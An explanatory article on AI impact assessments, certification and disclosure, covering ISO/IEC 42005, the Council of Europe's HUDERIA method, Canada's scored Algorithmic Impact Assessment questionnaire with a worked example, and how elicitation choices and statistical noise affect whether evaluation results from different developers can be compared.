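# Standard methods, certification and public disclosure for AI impact assessments

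## What are AI impact assessments, certificates and disclosures?

An AI impact assessment is a structured study of how an AI system may affect individuals, groups and society, and of the measures its makers or users take in response. Governments and companies assess software that helps decide who gets a job interview, a loan or a benefit payment, as well as the general-purpose models that underlie chatbots. Certification and disclosure accompany these assessments. In certification, an outside body states in writing that a system or an organisation meets stated requirements. Disclosure is the publication of what the assessors did and found.

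People in this field use its terms loosely. Bogen (2025) complains in *Assessing AI*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American civil liberties organisation, that "audit", "impact assessment" and "evaluation" are often used interchangeably. Product certification is older and has a stricter vocabulary, most of which applies to AI without much trouble. The easiest way to learn this vocabulary is to follow a single product.

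### One tool from first sketch to publication

Suppose a software company is building a tool that reads CVs and ranks job applicants, and a supermarket chain is thinking of buying it.

The company's product team starts with the **impact assessment**, ideally before it has built much. *AI assurance?* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, surveyed the methods then in use and found five components in most of them. First, the team identifies risks, usually by working through a list of prompts in a workshop. For example, the tool might mark people down for a gap in employment, and so rank mothers and the long-term sick lower. Second, the team prioritises the risks by likelihood, size and who would suffer. Third, it plans mitigations, and one of the options should be to drop the project. Fourth, it arranges monitoring, with a date or a trigger for looking at the risks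 again. Fifth, it communicates the findings to others. Setting priorities is a matter of judgement, so the result depends on who takes part. Canada's federal government leaves it to the project team, while a process for England's National Health Service brings in a panel of patients, doctors and nurses. The assessment produces an impact assessment report, for which there is now international guidance in ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025).

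Once a working version exists, the company's engineers run an **evaluation**, a test that measures what the tool does under stated conditions. Say they feed it 1,000 old applications, half from women and half from men, and it shortlists 150 of the women and 200 of the men. The selection rates are 30% and 40%. The impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group, is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. The engineers write this up in a test report. Someone must separately choose a threshold for deciding whether 0.75 is good enough.

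The ratio is also different from the harm. *Assembling Accountability* (2023), from the American research institute Data & Society, uses hiring to explain the distinction. In its example, an assessor can measure the impact, which is unequal error rates for men and women, but the harm is that somebody unfairly loses the chance of a job. Assessors therefore have to work out the harms before they decide what to measure.

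The supermarket wants more than the seller's own figures, so the software company hires an outside firm for an **audit**. The strict definition comes from ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment — Vocabulary and general principles* (2020), a joint publication of the two main international standards bodies. Under this definition, an auditor gathers relevant information about an object and evaluates it objectively to determine how far the object fulfils specified requirements. Someone must set those requirements before the audit begins. Here the auditors might recompute the impact ratio from the raw data and check whether the team carried out the mitigations it had planned. They then issue an audit report, which can record failures as well as passes.

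**Conformity assessment** means showing that a product, process or organisation meets specified requirements. It includes testing and auditing, after which somebody reviews the evidence and decides whether it is sufficient. If it is, they issue a statement of conformity. When a software company issues this statement about its own tool, it is called a declaration.

In **certification**, an independent body issues a certificate stating that a tool meets set requirements. The certificate applies for a set period and has a defined scope, such as version 3 of the tool when used to rank applicants for shop-floor jobs. The certifier repeats its checks at intervals, a process called surveillance, and can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the tool no longer meets the requirements. ISO/IEC notes that this assurance is not in itself a contractual or legal guarantee. Some industries require certification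 by law or contract, according to ISO's advice to businesses. In others, companies seek it to gain credibility with customers.

**Accreditation** is meant to give the supermarket a reason to trust the certifier. A higher body, usually the country's national accreditation body, examines whether the certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work, and formally attests that it is. Nobody examines the CV tool at this stage. Accreditation is optional, according to ISO's *How to become a certification body*, so two certificates that look alike may rest on quite different checks of the certifiers that issued them.

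**Disclosure** means publishing the whole assessment, a summary or only the headline numbers, either on the organisation's own website or in a public register. Developers of general-purpose models usually do this through a model report, which is released with the model and describes its abilities, tests, risks and safeguards. The Ada Lovelace Institute's survey found that Canadian agencies published their completed assessments on a government portal, while Microsoft kept its own internal. It also found that private companies were inconsistent about revealing whether an assessment had taken place at all.

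### What the assessors look at, and who they are

An assessor of the CV tool could examine the language model inside it, the deployed system or the software company itself. The company probably licensed the model from another developer. The deployed system is the tool as the supermarket has set it up, including its job descriptions, its cut-off score and the recruiters who may or may not read past the first page. The ISO/IEC vocabulary allows for all three as objects of conformity assessment, but a good result for one does not transfer to the others. For example, a capable model can sit inside a badly configured tool, and a company with careful procedures can still ship a tool that discriminates. The second case matters when a seller shows a certificate against ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard that covers how the company runs its processes.

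Testing a model for errors also misses the harms that come from a system working properly. Data & Society gives the example of facial recognition. Better accuracy would help prevent false matches, which can lead to wrongful arrests, but an accurate system can still frighten people away from a demonstration, and accuracy scores don't measure that effect. Bogen concludes that the most useful findings tend to come from assessing systems where people use them. Because changes are harder to make by then, she also wants assessment before release.

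It also matters who does the assessment. Standards bodies call an assessment first-party when it is done by the organisation that provides the object being assessed, or that is itself the object. It remains first-party if the organisation brings in a consultant whom it controls. A second-party assessment is done by someone with a user's interest in the object, such as a supermarket testing an AI tool before buying it. A third-party assessment is done by someone who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the object.

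AI researchers often define "second party" differently. In the literature that Bogen reviews, it commonly means a reviewer that has a contract with the company it reviews. Many academics would therefore call the audit firm in the example a second party, even though a certifier would call it a third party.

Partly for this reason, she prefers to describe independence in degrees. In her account, it depends on how much control the company has over which systems the assessors examine, what they may ask and what they may publish, and on whether the assessors hope for more work from the company or others like it. Self-assessment is at the low end. Insiders have the best access and can act early, but they may choose tests that are likely to turn out well, and companies often fail to act on bad results. Journalists, academics and advocacy groups who investigate without permission are at the high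 end, along with reviewers working under a court or regulator. People are more inclined to believe them, but those without legal backing can usually examine only the public version of a product, after its release, and may misread what they see.

Paid outside audits fall in the middle, and they differ a good deal among themselves. Bogen compares two audits of hiring software. HireVue, which sells video-interview assessments, retained the audit firm ORCAA; it published the report, but readers had to accept a legal agreement to see it, and the report did not state how much influence HireVue had over the wording. Pymetrics, another hiring company, had academics audit its software. They published their contract, protocol and budget. The money went to their university as a research grant, before they delivered results, and the company could block only proprietary information, which did not include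 the findings. Other scholars still objected to an apparent conflict of interest. A label such as "independently audited" would fit both cases, and it would tell a buyer very little about either. (Conflicts of interest among paid assessors are a large subject in their own right.)

### From environmental law to algorithms

The idea of assessing impact in advance comes from environmental law. President Nixon signed the National Environmental Policy Act on 1 January 1970. The US government's page *About NEPA* describes the Act's purpose as making federal agencies consider the consequences of their actions before they act. Agencies must prepare an environmental impact statement before a major project, and *The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (1969) requires them to make copies available to the public. The duty extended to private firms almost immediately, because courts applied the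 Act to any project that needed federal money or a federal permit (Selbst, 2021, *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*).

The statements soon had a bad reputation among the people who lived near the projects. *Privacy impact assessment* (Clarke, 2009), a history of the method, attributes this to laws that required only that a statement exist, so an agency could produce one that glossed over the problems and then carry on. Reformers responded by shifting attention from the document to a process of publication, public consultation, a second publication and review, with the statement as its end product.

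Privacy specialists adopted this broader version. Clarke traces the phrase "privacy impact assessment" to a local ordinance in Berkeley, California, in the early 1970s, but dates the practice itself to between 1995 and 2005. He distinguishes it from a compliance check, because it considers what people want and need as well as what the law requires, and from an audit, because it is done before the system is built. The European Union later included a related process, the data protection impact assessment, in its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

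*Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, April 2018), a proposal from the AI Now Institute in New York, applied impact assessments to software that public agencies use to make decisions. An agency would assess its own systems, give outside researchers a way to examine them, notify the public before acquiring new ones, invite comments, and give people a way to challenge an inadequate assessment or a harmful use. The paper contrasted this with the GDPR's version, which organisations do not have to share with the public and which has no built-in role for outside researchers.

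Reisman and colleagues wanted every system assessed before use, however the agency had acquired it. They had in mind a case in New Orleans, where the data analysis company Palantir had given the police its platform for free. Because there was no ordinary purchase, the city council had less chance to notice. When the arrangement came to light, the mayor's office declined to renew it. Canada was an early adopter of algorithmic impact assessment, but its version is less extensive. Officials fill in an online questionnaire, with 48 questions on risk and 33 on mitigation, for systems that federal bodies developed or bought after 1 April 2020.

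### The problems that standards are meant to solve

Most of these proposals concern whether an assessment is done, while standard methods, certificates and disclosure rules address problems that remain even when one is.

Buyers and the public cannot see how good an AI system is. The supermarket has no practical way to tell a careful CV tool from a careless one, and the applicants may not know that software ranked them. When Reisman and colleagues wrote, few American agencies had an explicit duty to disclose the systems they used, and the public depended on journalists, researchers and records requests to learn about them. A certificate takes the place of an inspection the buyer could not carry out, and disclosure gives outsiders something to examine.

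Developers choose their own tests. Selbst thinks some of this is unavoidable, because only a system's creators have the information and expertise an assessment needs, and any scheme will leave them some discretion in practice. If someone else fixed the method in advance, developers would have less discretion. For example, a software company could no longer try several ways of grouping applicants and report the one with the best ratio.

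Regulators cannot compare the reports they receive. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, observe that lawmakers may require a fairness assessment without specifying the method, benchmark or tool, so each company's evaluation comes out differently. They propose a chain that runs from the law to a standard, then to a test procedure, a measuring tool and finally a certificate. Disagreements over method can be quite basic. Bogen describes an impasse between the lending company Upstart and the monitor reviewing its loan model over how to allow for statistical uncertainty when judging whether an equally accurate but less discriminatory model existed.

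The main worry is that a standard form becomes a box-ticking exercise. Environmental statements are the obvious precedent, and their record is mixed. Reisman and colleagues grant that the statements have by no means solved environmental degradation, but report that they have made federal agencies more sensitive to environmental values. Clarke specified that a privacy assessment is "not a mere checklist" for junior staff or lawyers to tick through. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* already describes Canada's questionnaire as "checklist-style".

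Fixed questions and fixed numbers make forms comparable, but they also make them easy to fill in without thinking. If the CV tool's form requires only the impact ratio between men and women, the company can bring that figure up to 1.0 while the tool still rejects both men and women with gaps in their employment. Bogen warns that work on a chosen metric can draw effort away from the underlying problem until the metric loses its meaning. She would keep the fixed tests and run open-ended inquiry beside them, so that findings from each can change the other. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability, from the Ground Up* stresses that scholars, public-interest advocates and people from affected communities should help develop the methods, and that industry should not develop them alone.

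## What steps does a standard impact assessment follow, and can impact be scored?

ISO and IEC have standardised the steps of an impact assessment but left the answers to whoever carries it out. Canada's federal government went further by fixing the questions, the points for each answer and the duties that follow from the total score. The Council of Europe's method falls between the two, with set headings for judging how bad a harm would be but no set way of combining those judgements into a total.

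### The steps in ISO/IEC 42005

A joint ISO and IEC committee on AI prepared ISO/IEC 42005, which came out in May 2025. It is 39 pages long and costs 181 Swiss francs. ISO (2025) describes it as guidance for organisations of any size or sector that develop, provide or use AI systems. One part covers the assessment process, and another covers the document it should produce.

Much of the process comes before the assessment itself. The organisation writes down how its assessments will work, fits them into the management processes it already runs, such as privacy or security reviews, and decides when to do them. ISO recommends assessing a system throughout its life, from design to monitoring after release, and updating the results as needed. For the CV tool in the previous section, that could mean one assessment when the team has only a rough design, another before the supermarket starts using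 the tool, and a third if the supermarket later uses it to choose store managers.

Next, the software company decides whether the scope is its own software alone or the tool as the supermarket will run it, and names the people who will do the work.

The company then sets thresholds, probably the step that most influences the outcome. It decides which uses count as sensitive, which uses to restrict, and what scale to use for rating impacts. It might treat any use that affects who gets a job as sensitive and review it more fully. It might also restrict automatic rejection, so that customers need the legal department's agreement to turn that feature on. Another company could set both thresholds differently and follow the standard equally well.

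The team then performs the assessment, analyses the results, and records and reports them. Someone with authority approves the assessment or sends it back. After approval, the organisation monitors the system and reviews the assessment from time to time.

The written assessment begins by describing what the system does, its purpose, and its intended and unintended uses. The team then documents the data and their quality, the algorithms and models, and the deployment environment, including the geographical area and languages. At this point the team should notice, for example, if a CV tool was tested on British applications but sold in Belgium. Next, the team identifies the people the system affects directly and other interested parties. It then sets out the actual and reasonably foreseeable impacts, including benefits, harms, system failures and misuse, and the measures it will take in response.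 Annexes provide a taxonomy of harms and benefits and a sample template that companies new to impact assessments can copy.

Strictly speaking, nobody can certify a company against ISO/IEC 42005, because a certificate confirms that requirements are met and this standard contains only recommendations. ISO and IEC write requirements with "shall" and recommendations with "should", and a company that departs from a "should" has not failed a requirement. ISO gives the role in conformity assessment to ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard, and an annex to 42005 explains how to use the two together. A certification firm could turn the guidance into its own checklist and issue certificates against that, but a buyer would need to read the checklist to know what the certificate covers.

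Guidance of this kind also leaves results hard to compare. Suppose two companies sell CV-screening tools, and both find an impact ratio of 0.75 for women. One rates the impact "moderate" because applicants can look for work elsewhere. The other rates it "severe" because its customer is the largest employer in town. Both have followed every step and given a sensible reason. A buyer who sees only the ratings would conclude that the first tool is safer, even though the ratings differ because of the scales and the judgement of the people who applied them.

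### Starting from human rights

The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) starts from people's rights. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 countries and is separate from the EU. The Alan Turing Institute in London drafted the original proposal for the Council, whose committee on AI adopted the method in November 2024. Countries that join the Council's treaty on AI may use the method, adapt it or choose something else. The Council wants HUDERIA to work alongside ISO's standards and the fundamental rights impact assessment in the EU's AI Act.

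The assessment begins with a context-based risk analysis. The team describes the system and the people it may affect, then lists risk factors in the system's field of use, design and deployment. For the CV tool, these might include a history of discrimination in the trade, training data from past hiring decisions, and recruiters who haven't been trained to use the software. The Council treats risk factors as conditions associated with harm, whether or not they cause it. The team then uses this list to work out which rights the system could affect and how the effects would differ between groups.

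The next step is triage. If the system is unlikely to affect anyone's rights, the assessment can stop there, so teams don't have to put harmless software through a long process. It can also stop if the team concludes that nobody should build the system. A set of "zero questions" helps the team decide this: whether existing methods would solve the problem better, whether the available data are good enough, and whether the organisation has the people and money to deal with the risks.

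Systems that pose significant risks may go on to a consultation with the people they affect, a fuller assessment, and a mitigation plan that can include remedies for people who are harmed. Before the consultation, team members consider how their education, income and position might stop them from noticing some harms. But the team or the authority in charge decides whether to consult anyone.

In the fuller assessment, the team judges the severity of each harm by its scale (how serious it is), scope (how many people it reaches and for how long) and reversibility (how far anyone could restore those people to their earlier situation). The team estimates probability separately.

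These headings can reveal harms that a single rating of high, medium or low would miss. For example, the CV tool might misread applications from people who went to schools for the deaf and rank nearly all of them at the bottom. A simple headcount would make the problem look small because few applicants are harmed. But the Council also has assessors consider exposure, the proportion of a group that the system harms, which in this case is close to 100%.

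The Council leaves open how to combine the ratings. Teams may use a formula, a matrix, a set of rules or plain discussion, and the choice can change the answer. Suppose a team rates each part of severity from 1 to 4, where 4 is worst, and considers two harms that are equally probable:

| Harm | Scale | Scope | Difficulty of reversing | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool rejects nearly all deaf applicants | 4 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 |
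| Tool marks down anyone with a gap in employment | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 18 |

A team that adds the ratings will deal with the deaf applicants first, while a team that multiplies them will start with the employment gaps. The Council sensibly suggests that any formula should account for grave harms to a few people as well as lighter harms to many, but this would not settle which to address first here. Teams may also change the order of the elements or use only some of them, so readers can't learn much about what a company did from a statement that it "applied HUDERIA".

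### Canada's questionnaire as a calculation

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers systems that federal institutions use to make an administrative decision about a client, or to help an official make one. The institution must complete a questionnaire, called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, at the start of the design phase and again before launch, to check that the answers describe the system it actually built.

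The questionnaire keeps growing. In 2024 the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions. The current edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which dates from May 2026, has 65 and 41. The risk questions carry different weights and fall into six areas:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Share of total |
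|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13% |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10% |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9% |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5% |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 31% |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 33% |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** | |

The mitigation questions concern consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. They add up to a mitigation score with a maximum of 77. The tool then compares the two scores:

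- If the mitigation score is below 80% of its maximum, the current score equals the raw impact score.
- If the mitigation score is 80% of its maximum or more, the current score is the raw impact score minus 15%, or 0.85 × the raw score.

The current score, expressed as a percentage, determines which of four impact levels the system is assigned. The Secretariat does not specify the denominator. The calculations below assume it is the maximum raw score, 169, which is the natural reading.

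Each level brings its own duties, and some of them differ sharply:

| Level | Score | Who may make the final decision | Who must approve the system | Staff training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (little or no impact) | 0–25% | The system alone | No special approval | None |
| II (moderate) | 26–50% | The system alone | No special approval | Documentation |
| III (high) | 51–75% | A human | Deputy head of the institution | Documentation and courses |
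| IV (very high) | 76–100% | A human | Treasury Board | Documentation and recurring courses, with a check that staff completed them |

Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, systems at Levels II, III and IV also need a peer review. The review must involve at least one qualified expert at Levels II and III, and at least two at Level IV.

The duties in the table come from the directive's April 2023 text. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* records further amendments in June 2025, which strengthened testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials. The government's 2024 draft of those amendments, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, would require departments to document complaints, unexpected impacts and cases in which staff overrode the system, and to correct the problems these revealed.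 Higher impact levels still require more human involvement and a more rigorous type of peer review.

#### A worked example

For example, a department building a system to decide who gets home repair grants might give answers that score 12 points for the project, 9 for the system, 8 for the algorithm, 5 for the decision, 28 for impact and 28 for data. Its raw impact score would be 90 out of 169, or 53%.

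The department has taken many precautions, and its mitigation score is 61 out of a maximum of 77, or 79.2%. This is just under the 80% threshold, so the current score stays at 90 and the system is at Level III. An official must make the final decision on every application, and the deputy head must approve the system before the department starts using it.

Now the department adds one more mitigation measure, worth one point. Its mitigation score rises to 62, or 80.5%. The tool then deducts 15% from the raw score of 90, leaving 76.5, or 45% of 169. The system drops to Level II, so the software may now refuse applicants without a human decision, and the directive no longer requires the deputy head's approval.

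The deduction can lower the level only of systems that score a little above a boundary. On the same assumption, these are systems with raw scores of roughly 26–29%, 51–58% and 76–88%, and none of them falls by more than one level. A system with a raw score of 40% stays at Level II and one at 95% stays at Level IV, however well the department manages the risks.

The measures that the directive sets for each level do not affect the score. A Level III department that appoints its reviewers and trains its staff remains at Level III, and can change its level only by completing a new assessment with updated information.

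### What the published results reveal

Departments must publish the final results in English and French on the Government of Canada's open data portal, where they are available as PDFs and machine-readable JSON files. Veterans Affairs Canada, for example, has posted detailed results for its automation of disability benefit decisions. Researchers can therefore compare answers from different departments question by question, which few companies allow.

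One of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a machine-learning system for managing the workload of employment insurance claims. Under an earlier version of the questionnaire, the system received a raw impact score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. Its current score was also 30, so its precautions did not reduce the score, but it was already at Level I. The form lists "None" under the requirements for peer review, gender-based analysis and notice to clients. Without the duty to publish, claimants would have had no obvious way to learn that the system existed.

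In August 2024, more than four years after the duty took effect for new systems, the World Privacy Forum (2024), an American research group, counted only 22 published assessments. In November 2025 the Canadian government released its first register of AI systems, and Das and Ahmed (2026) analysed all 409 entries. The gap between 22 and 409 suggests that most of the government's AI has no published score. It does not prove that departments broke the rules, because the counts are 15 months apart and the register covers government AI in general, whereas the directive covers only systems that bear on decisions about clients. Das and Ahmed add that a register is never neutral, because the choice of what to list affects what the public can hold the government to account for.

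In the government's own review, *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies found that the rules were unclear about when departments had to release an assessment and did not require them to publish peer reviews. Since amendments in 2023, departments have had to publish both the assessment and the findings of the peer review before they launch a system (*Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026).

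Quality has been harder to fix. When the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat consulted outsiders for that review, they wanted better assessments and an easier way to find them. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has since written a guide to improve the "consistency and quality" of the answers. It would hardly have needed one if fixed questions produced uniform answers by themselves. (How far separate assessors agree about the same system is a question for the next section.)

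The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes an immigration lawyer who uses the published assessments to understand decisions about his clients. The written explanations are presumably more useful to him than the score, because he needs to know what the software did with a client's file.

### What the score hides

The case for a score is strong. Officials cannot simply declare their system low-risk, because they have to answer specific questions and publish the answers, and their duties follow automatically. The form for American federal agencies lacks these automatic duties. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), a classroom study that compared several forms, found that it had no review process and named nobody an agency could contact for help.

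But somebody has to choose the weights. In Canada's tool, the questions about data can contribute 55 points, and those about the effects on people's rights, health, finances and surroundings can contribute 52. A system that scored the maximum for impact and for the decision itself, and nothing elsewhere, would have 60 points, or 36%. That is Level II, so the software could make final decisions alone. A real system would pick up points in other areas, and with about 26 more it would reach Level III. Even so, the maximum score for impact does not guarantee that a human will make the decision. A different panel of experts could reasonably have chosen weights that did. The Secretariat publishes the maximum for each area, so outsiders can see the weights and argue about them. It attributes the design to best practices and consultation, which does not explain why data should count for slightly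 more than impact.

Consultation accounts for 10 of the 77 points in the mitigation score. A department that consulted nobody and earned none of those points could still score 67, or 87%, and receive the full deduction.

Some of the rules also make the score easier to game. The tool calculates the result as soon as the official has answered, so a team that scores just above a boundary can go back and see which answers would bring it below. Officials need to produce documentary evidence only on request. The instructions also tell them to select the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. This is prudent for mitigation questions, since the department gets no credit for a precaution it cannot confirm. But on risk questions, it gives a team that has not found out whether its system harms a group a lower risk score than a team that checked and found that it does.

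Although none of this shows that departments cheat, the level summarizes what a department said about itself, so a reader should check the answers before relying on it. A peer reviewer could catch a doubtful answer, but a system doesn't need peer review if doubtful answers have placed it at Level I.

An assessment can rate impacts without the rating having any legal consequence. Züger, State and Winter (2026), in *Impact Matters!*, propose the Impact-AI method for projects that claim to use AI "for good", for example to track endangered species. Outside auditors interview the people running a project already in operation about its governance, how it is supposed to bring about its benefits, its model and data, and its social, environmental and economic effects. The auditors then rate the findings against a catalogue of criteria and publish an overview that non-specialists can discuss.

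Züger and colleagues designed the method for researchers, public bodies and campaign groups, and it offers no label or check of legal compliance. In their view, an auditor cannot verify that a project is in the public interest, because a community has to work that out through fair negotiation. An auditor can, however, examine whether the project gave public reasons for using AI, let the people it affects influence the design, and allowed outsiders to validate its results. Because no permission or exemption depends on the rating, projects have less reason to game it, but those with something to hide also have less reason to take part.

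### Judging the methods themselves

Faced with so many designs, an organisation needs some way to choose. Skoric, Sileno and Ghebreab (2024), in *Roles of Standardised Criteria in Assessing Societal Impact of AI*, start from an earlier review of 38 methods, which found a lack of coherence on key aspects. They went through the literature on privacy, environmental, health and human rights assessments, as well as the newer debate about AI, and drew up 25 questions to put to any method. There are five questions in each of five groups:

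- **Normative framework.** Does the assessment rest on international human rights law? Can its results stop the project? Does anyone enforce it?
- **Process.** Does it start early enough to influence the design? Are the assessors independent? Does a named person approve the result?
- **Methodology.** Are there scales for likelihood and severity? Does the team consider intended uses as well as misuse, and weigh benefits against harms for each right?
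- **Engagement.** Must the team identify and consult outsiders, let them comment on the findings, and tell them what became of their comments?
- **Oversight.** Does someone outside review the assessment? Must the organisation publish at least a summary, and keep monitoring the system?

Their reasons are mostly practical. For instance, they warn assessors against assuming that a system's intended use is beneficial and looking for harm only in misuse. They also insist that the assessment be part of a wider governance system, because an assessment that cannot affect any decision would be "sterile".

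*Critical Criteria for AI Impact Assessment* (2024) used criteria in the same five groups to judge how well the processes of ISO, the American standards agency NIST and the engineers' association IEEE serve ethics and human rights. ISO/IEC 42005 was not yet final at the time, so the paper's judgement may not apply to the published standard.

The published standard does well on the questions about roles, approval, unintended uses and monitoring, each of which has its own section. It has sections on identifying interested parties but none devoted to consulting them, to the independence of assessors or to publication. A company could follow the whole outline using only its own staff and never publish the result.

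HUDERIA rests on human rights law, includes an explicit point at which to abandon a project, and devotes a whole stage to consultation. These are its main strengths and the weakest areas of ISO's standard, but nearly every part of HUDERIA is optional. Canada's tool is strongest on publication and on the duties that follow from a result, and it brings in outside experts from Level II. However, no score rules a system out. At Level IV, the department may go ahead only with the Treasury Board's approval.

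Skoric and colleagues doubt that one method could suit every context, and they do not weight their 25 questions. Without weights, they avoid the difficulty with Canada's points, but they also cannot say whether a method that passes 20 questions is better than one that passes 15 when only the second publishes its findings.

### Whether AI helps assessors find more

An assessment can rate only the harms that someone has thought of. Teams usually look for harms by brainstorming, and companies already sell AI tools that suggest risks. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) examined eight research tools and found that all of them supported individuals but did not account for how teams work together.

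Researchers designed AI assistance for groups assessing the impacts of AI systems, with the help of 28 people in five workshops, then tested it in ten more workshops with 54 people. Some teams used a "futures wheel", on which they wrote the direct consequences of an AI system becoming common, then the consequences of those, working outwards through three rings. Others used "empathy mapping", in which they chose a particular person and described what that person would see, hear, think and feel. Teams in a control condition had only a blank canvas. All teams listed impacts, sorted them into benefits and risks, and proposed mitigations. The researchers compared teams with and without AI assistance on the quality of their results (for example, whether the impacts were plausible and unusual) and on how participants felt about the session.

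The effect of AI assistance depended heavily on the system being assessed. It improved both the quality of teams' work and their experience of it when they considered a chatbot companion, but did little for quality when they considered software that allocates kidneys for transplant. Govers and colleagues suggest that current AI may be of limited use for tasks that require deep expertise.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiment cannot establish it. The researchers deliberately chose two systems that also differ in whether they act in the physical world and in their risk category under EU law, and any of these differences could have affected the results. Ten workshops is also a small sample, given that the teams varied in method, subject and whether they had help.

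Participants used the AI less when thinking up impacts than when grouping them and planning mitigations, and they preferred to start the exchange themselves. Govers and colleagues therefore recommend that an AI assistant give hints rather than solutions in the early stage, and step in unprompted only when a team is stuck or has run out of ideas. They recommend leaving the ideas to the team and using the AI for the tedious work of sorting and refining.

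## What makes results from different developers comparable?

Two results are comparable when any difference between them comes from the systems, not from how people tested those systems. A standard process does not guarantee this. In the previous section, two companies followed the same steps, found the same impact ratio and still rated their CV tools differently. Seven choices can each shift a result, so developers need to make the same choices, or at least publish the ones they made.

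| Choice | How two honest reports can differ |
|---|---|
| Harm measured | One developer counts insults and another counts dangerous instructions, but both call the result "harmful output" |
| Thing tested | One tests the bare model, another the finished product with its filters on |
| Test items | One uses 200 easy questions, another 200 hard ones |
| Elicitation | One allows a single attempt, another ten attempts and a web browser |
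| Scoring | One passes only runs that meet every safety criterion, another reports the share of criteria met |
| Threshold | One sends outputs below 99% confidence to a human, another those below 90% |
| Uncertainty | One reports 82%, another 82% give or take 5 points |

Publishing a choice is cheaper than standardising it, and sometimes it is enough. A reader who knows that one company left its filters on and another turned them off can at least decline to compare the two figures. (STREAM, a checklist for reporting biological and chemical tests, covers many of these details.)

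### Measuring the right thing

**Construct validity** is the degree to which a test measures what its users think it measures. Suppose two developers give their models a written chemistry exam and report the marks as a measure of chemical weapons risk. The exam tests knowledge, but somebody trying to make a weapon would also have to obtain materials, choose a workable method and recover from mistakes. The model with the higher mark may be less helpful with those tasks, so the exam could rank the two models' risk in the wrong order.

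An uplift study comes closer to measuring the harm than an exam does. Researchers give one group of people the model and another group only the usual resources, such as an internet search, and compare how well the groups do. These studies cost far more than exams, so developers run fewer of them.

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published *Best Practice*, its advice for outside testers. *Best Practice* recommends that testers define what they want to measure before they choose a test, explain how the tasks relate to it, and read some of the questions themselves. It also warns that once testers decide to use automatic marking, they face pressure to measure whatever a computer can mark.

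**Reproducibility** means that another team can repeat the test and get the same result. A test can be reproducible without being valid. For example, a chemistry exam that measures only knowledge is not a valid test of practical skill, even if a hundred laboratories give it and report the same marks.

### One attempt or ten

Elicitation is the set of prompts, tools, attempts and fine-tuning that testers use to draw out a model's full ability. The number of attempts is the easiest of these to quantify.

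Suppose a model succeeds on 10% of single attempts at a set of hacking tasks. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails ten in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so the chance that it succeeds at least once is about 0.65. One developer could honestly report a 10% success rate, and another, allowing ten attempts per task, could honestly report 65% for the same model. A reader would think one developer's model was more than six times as capable as the other's.

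A score based on one attempt per task can't be converted into a score based on ten attempts without more information. If a model has a 10% chance of solving each task on every attempt, ten attempts will raise its score well above 10%. If it always solves one task in ten and never solves the other nine, its score will stay at 10%. Real tests fall somewhere in between, so a developer would need to publish the number of successes on each task.

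The right figure depends on the harm. A hacker who can see that a break-in failed will try again, so the ten-attempt figure is closer to the risk. The CV tool ranks each applicant only once, so the single-attempt figure is more relevant. If a tool has to work every time, its chance of success falls with repetition. A model that handles 90% of refund requests correctly has only a 35% chance of getting ten in a row right. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment submitted to the American standards agency NIST, calls accuracy "necessary but insufficient" and asks for reliability to be a separate testing objective.

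The International Network lists other settings that testers should record. One is reasoning effort, the amount of work a model does before answering. Another is the company hosting the model, since two hosts may serve models with the same name but different abilities. Testers should also state whether the safeguards were on and describe any attempts to get around them.

Developers don't always need to use the same prompt for their results to be comparable. The International Network distinguishes between marking, which should always be the same, and the way testers obtain the answers, which depends on what the test is meant to find out. A prompt that works well for one model may work poorly for another, so if governments want to know the most that each model can do, testers should adapt the prompt to each.

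Letting each developer tailor prompts to its own model is sensible, but it brings back some of the discretion that standard methods were supposed to remove. A developer that hopes for a low score on a dangerous ability can stop improving the prompt early. Testers could instead agree on a budget, such as the same number of attempts and expert hours for each model. This would show readers how much effort each developer had made, although the elicitation might still not be equally good.

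### When a gap is only noise

Even if two developers test in the same way, chance will separate their scores. The usual measure of this is the standard error. For a success rate *p* on *n* independent test items, it is:

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Suppose one developer's model scores 80% on 200 questions and another's scores 85% on a different 200 from the same pool. The standard errors are 2.8 and 2.5 percentage points, so the standard error of the gap is √(2.8² + 2.5²), or 3.8 points. By the usual rule of thumb, a gap smaller than about twice its standard error, here 7.6 points, could easily be noise. The 5-point lead therefore gives a buyer little evidence that the second model is better. With 2,000 questions each, the standard error of the gap would shrink to 1.2 points, and the same lead would almost certainly be real.

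An easier remedy is to give both models the same questions and publish each model's answer to every question. Suppose the models get the same result on 186 of 200 questions. Of the other 14, the second model alone gets 12 right and the first model alone gets 2 right. The gap is again 5 points, but if the models were equally good, a split at least this lopsided would occur only about 1.3% of the time. A reader who has only the two percentages cannot do this calculation.

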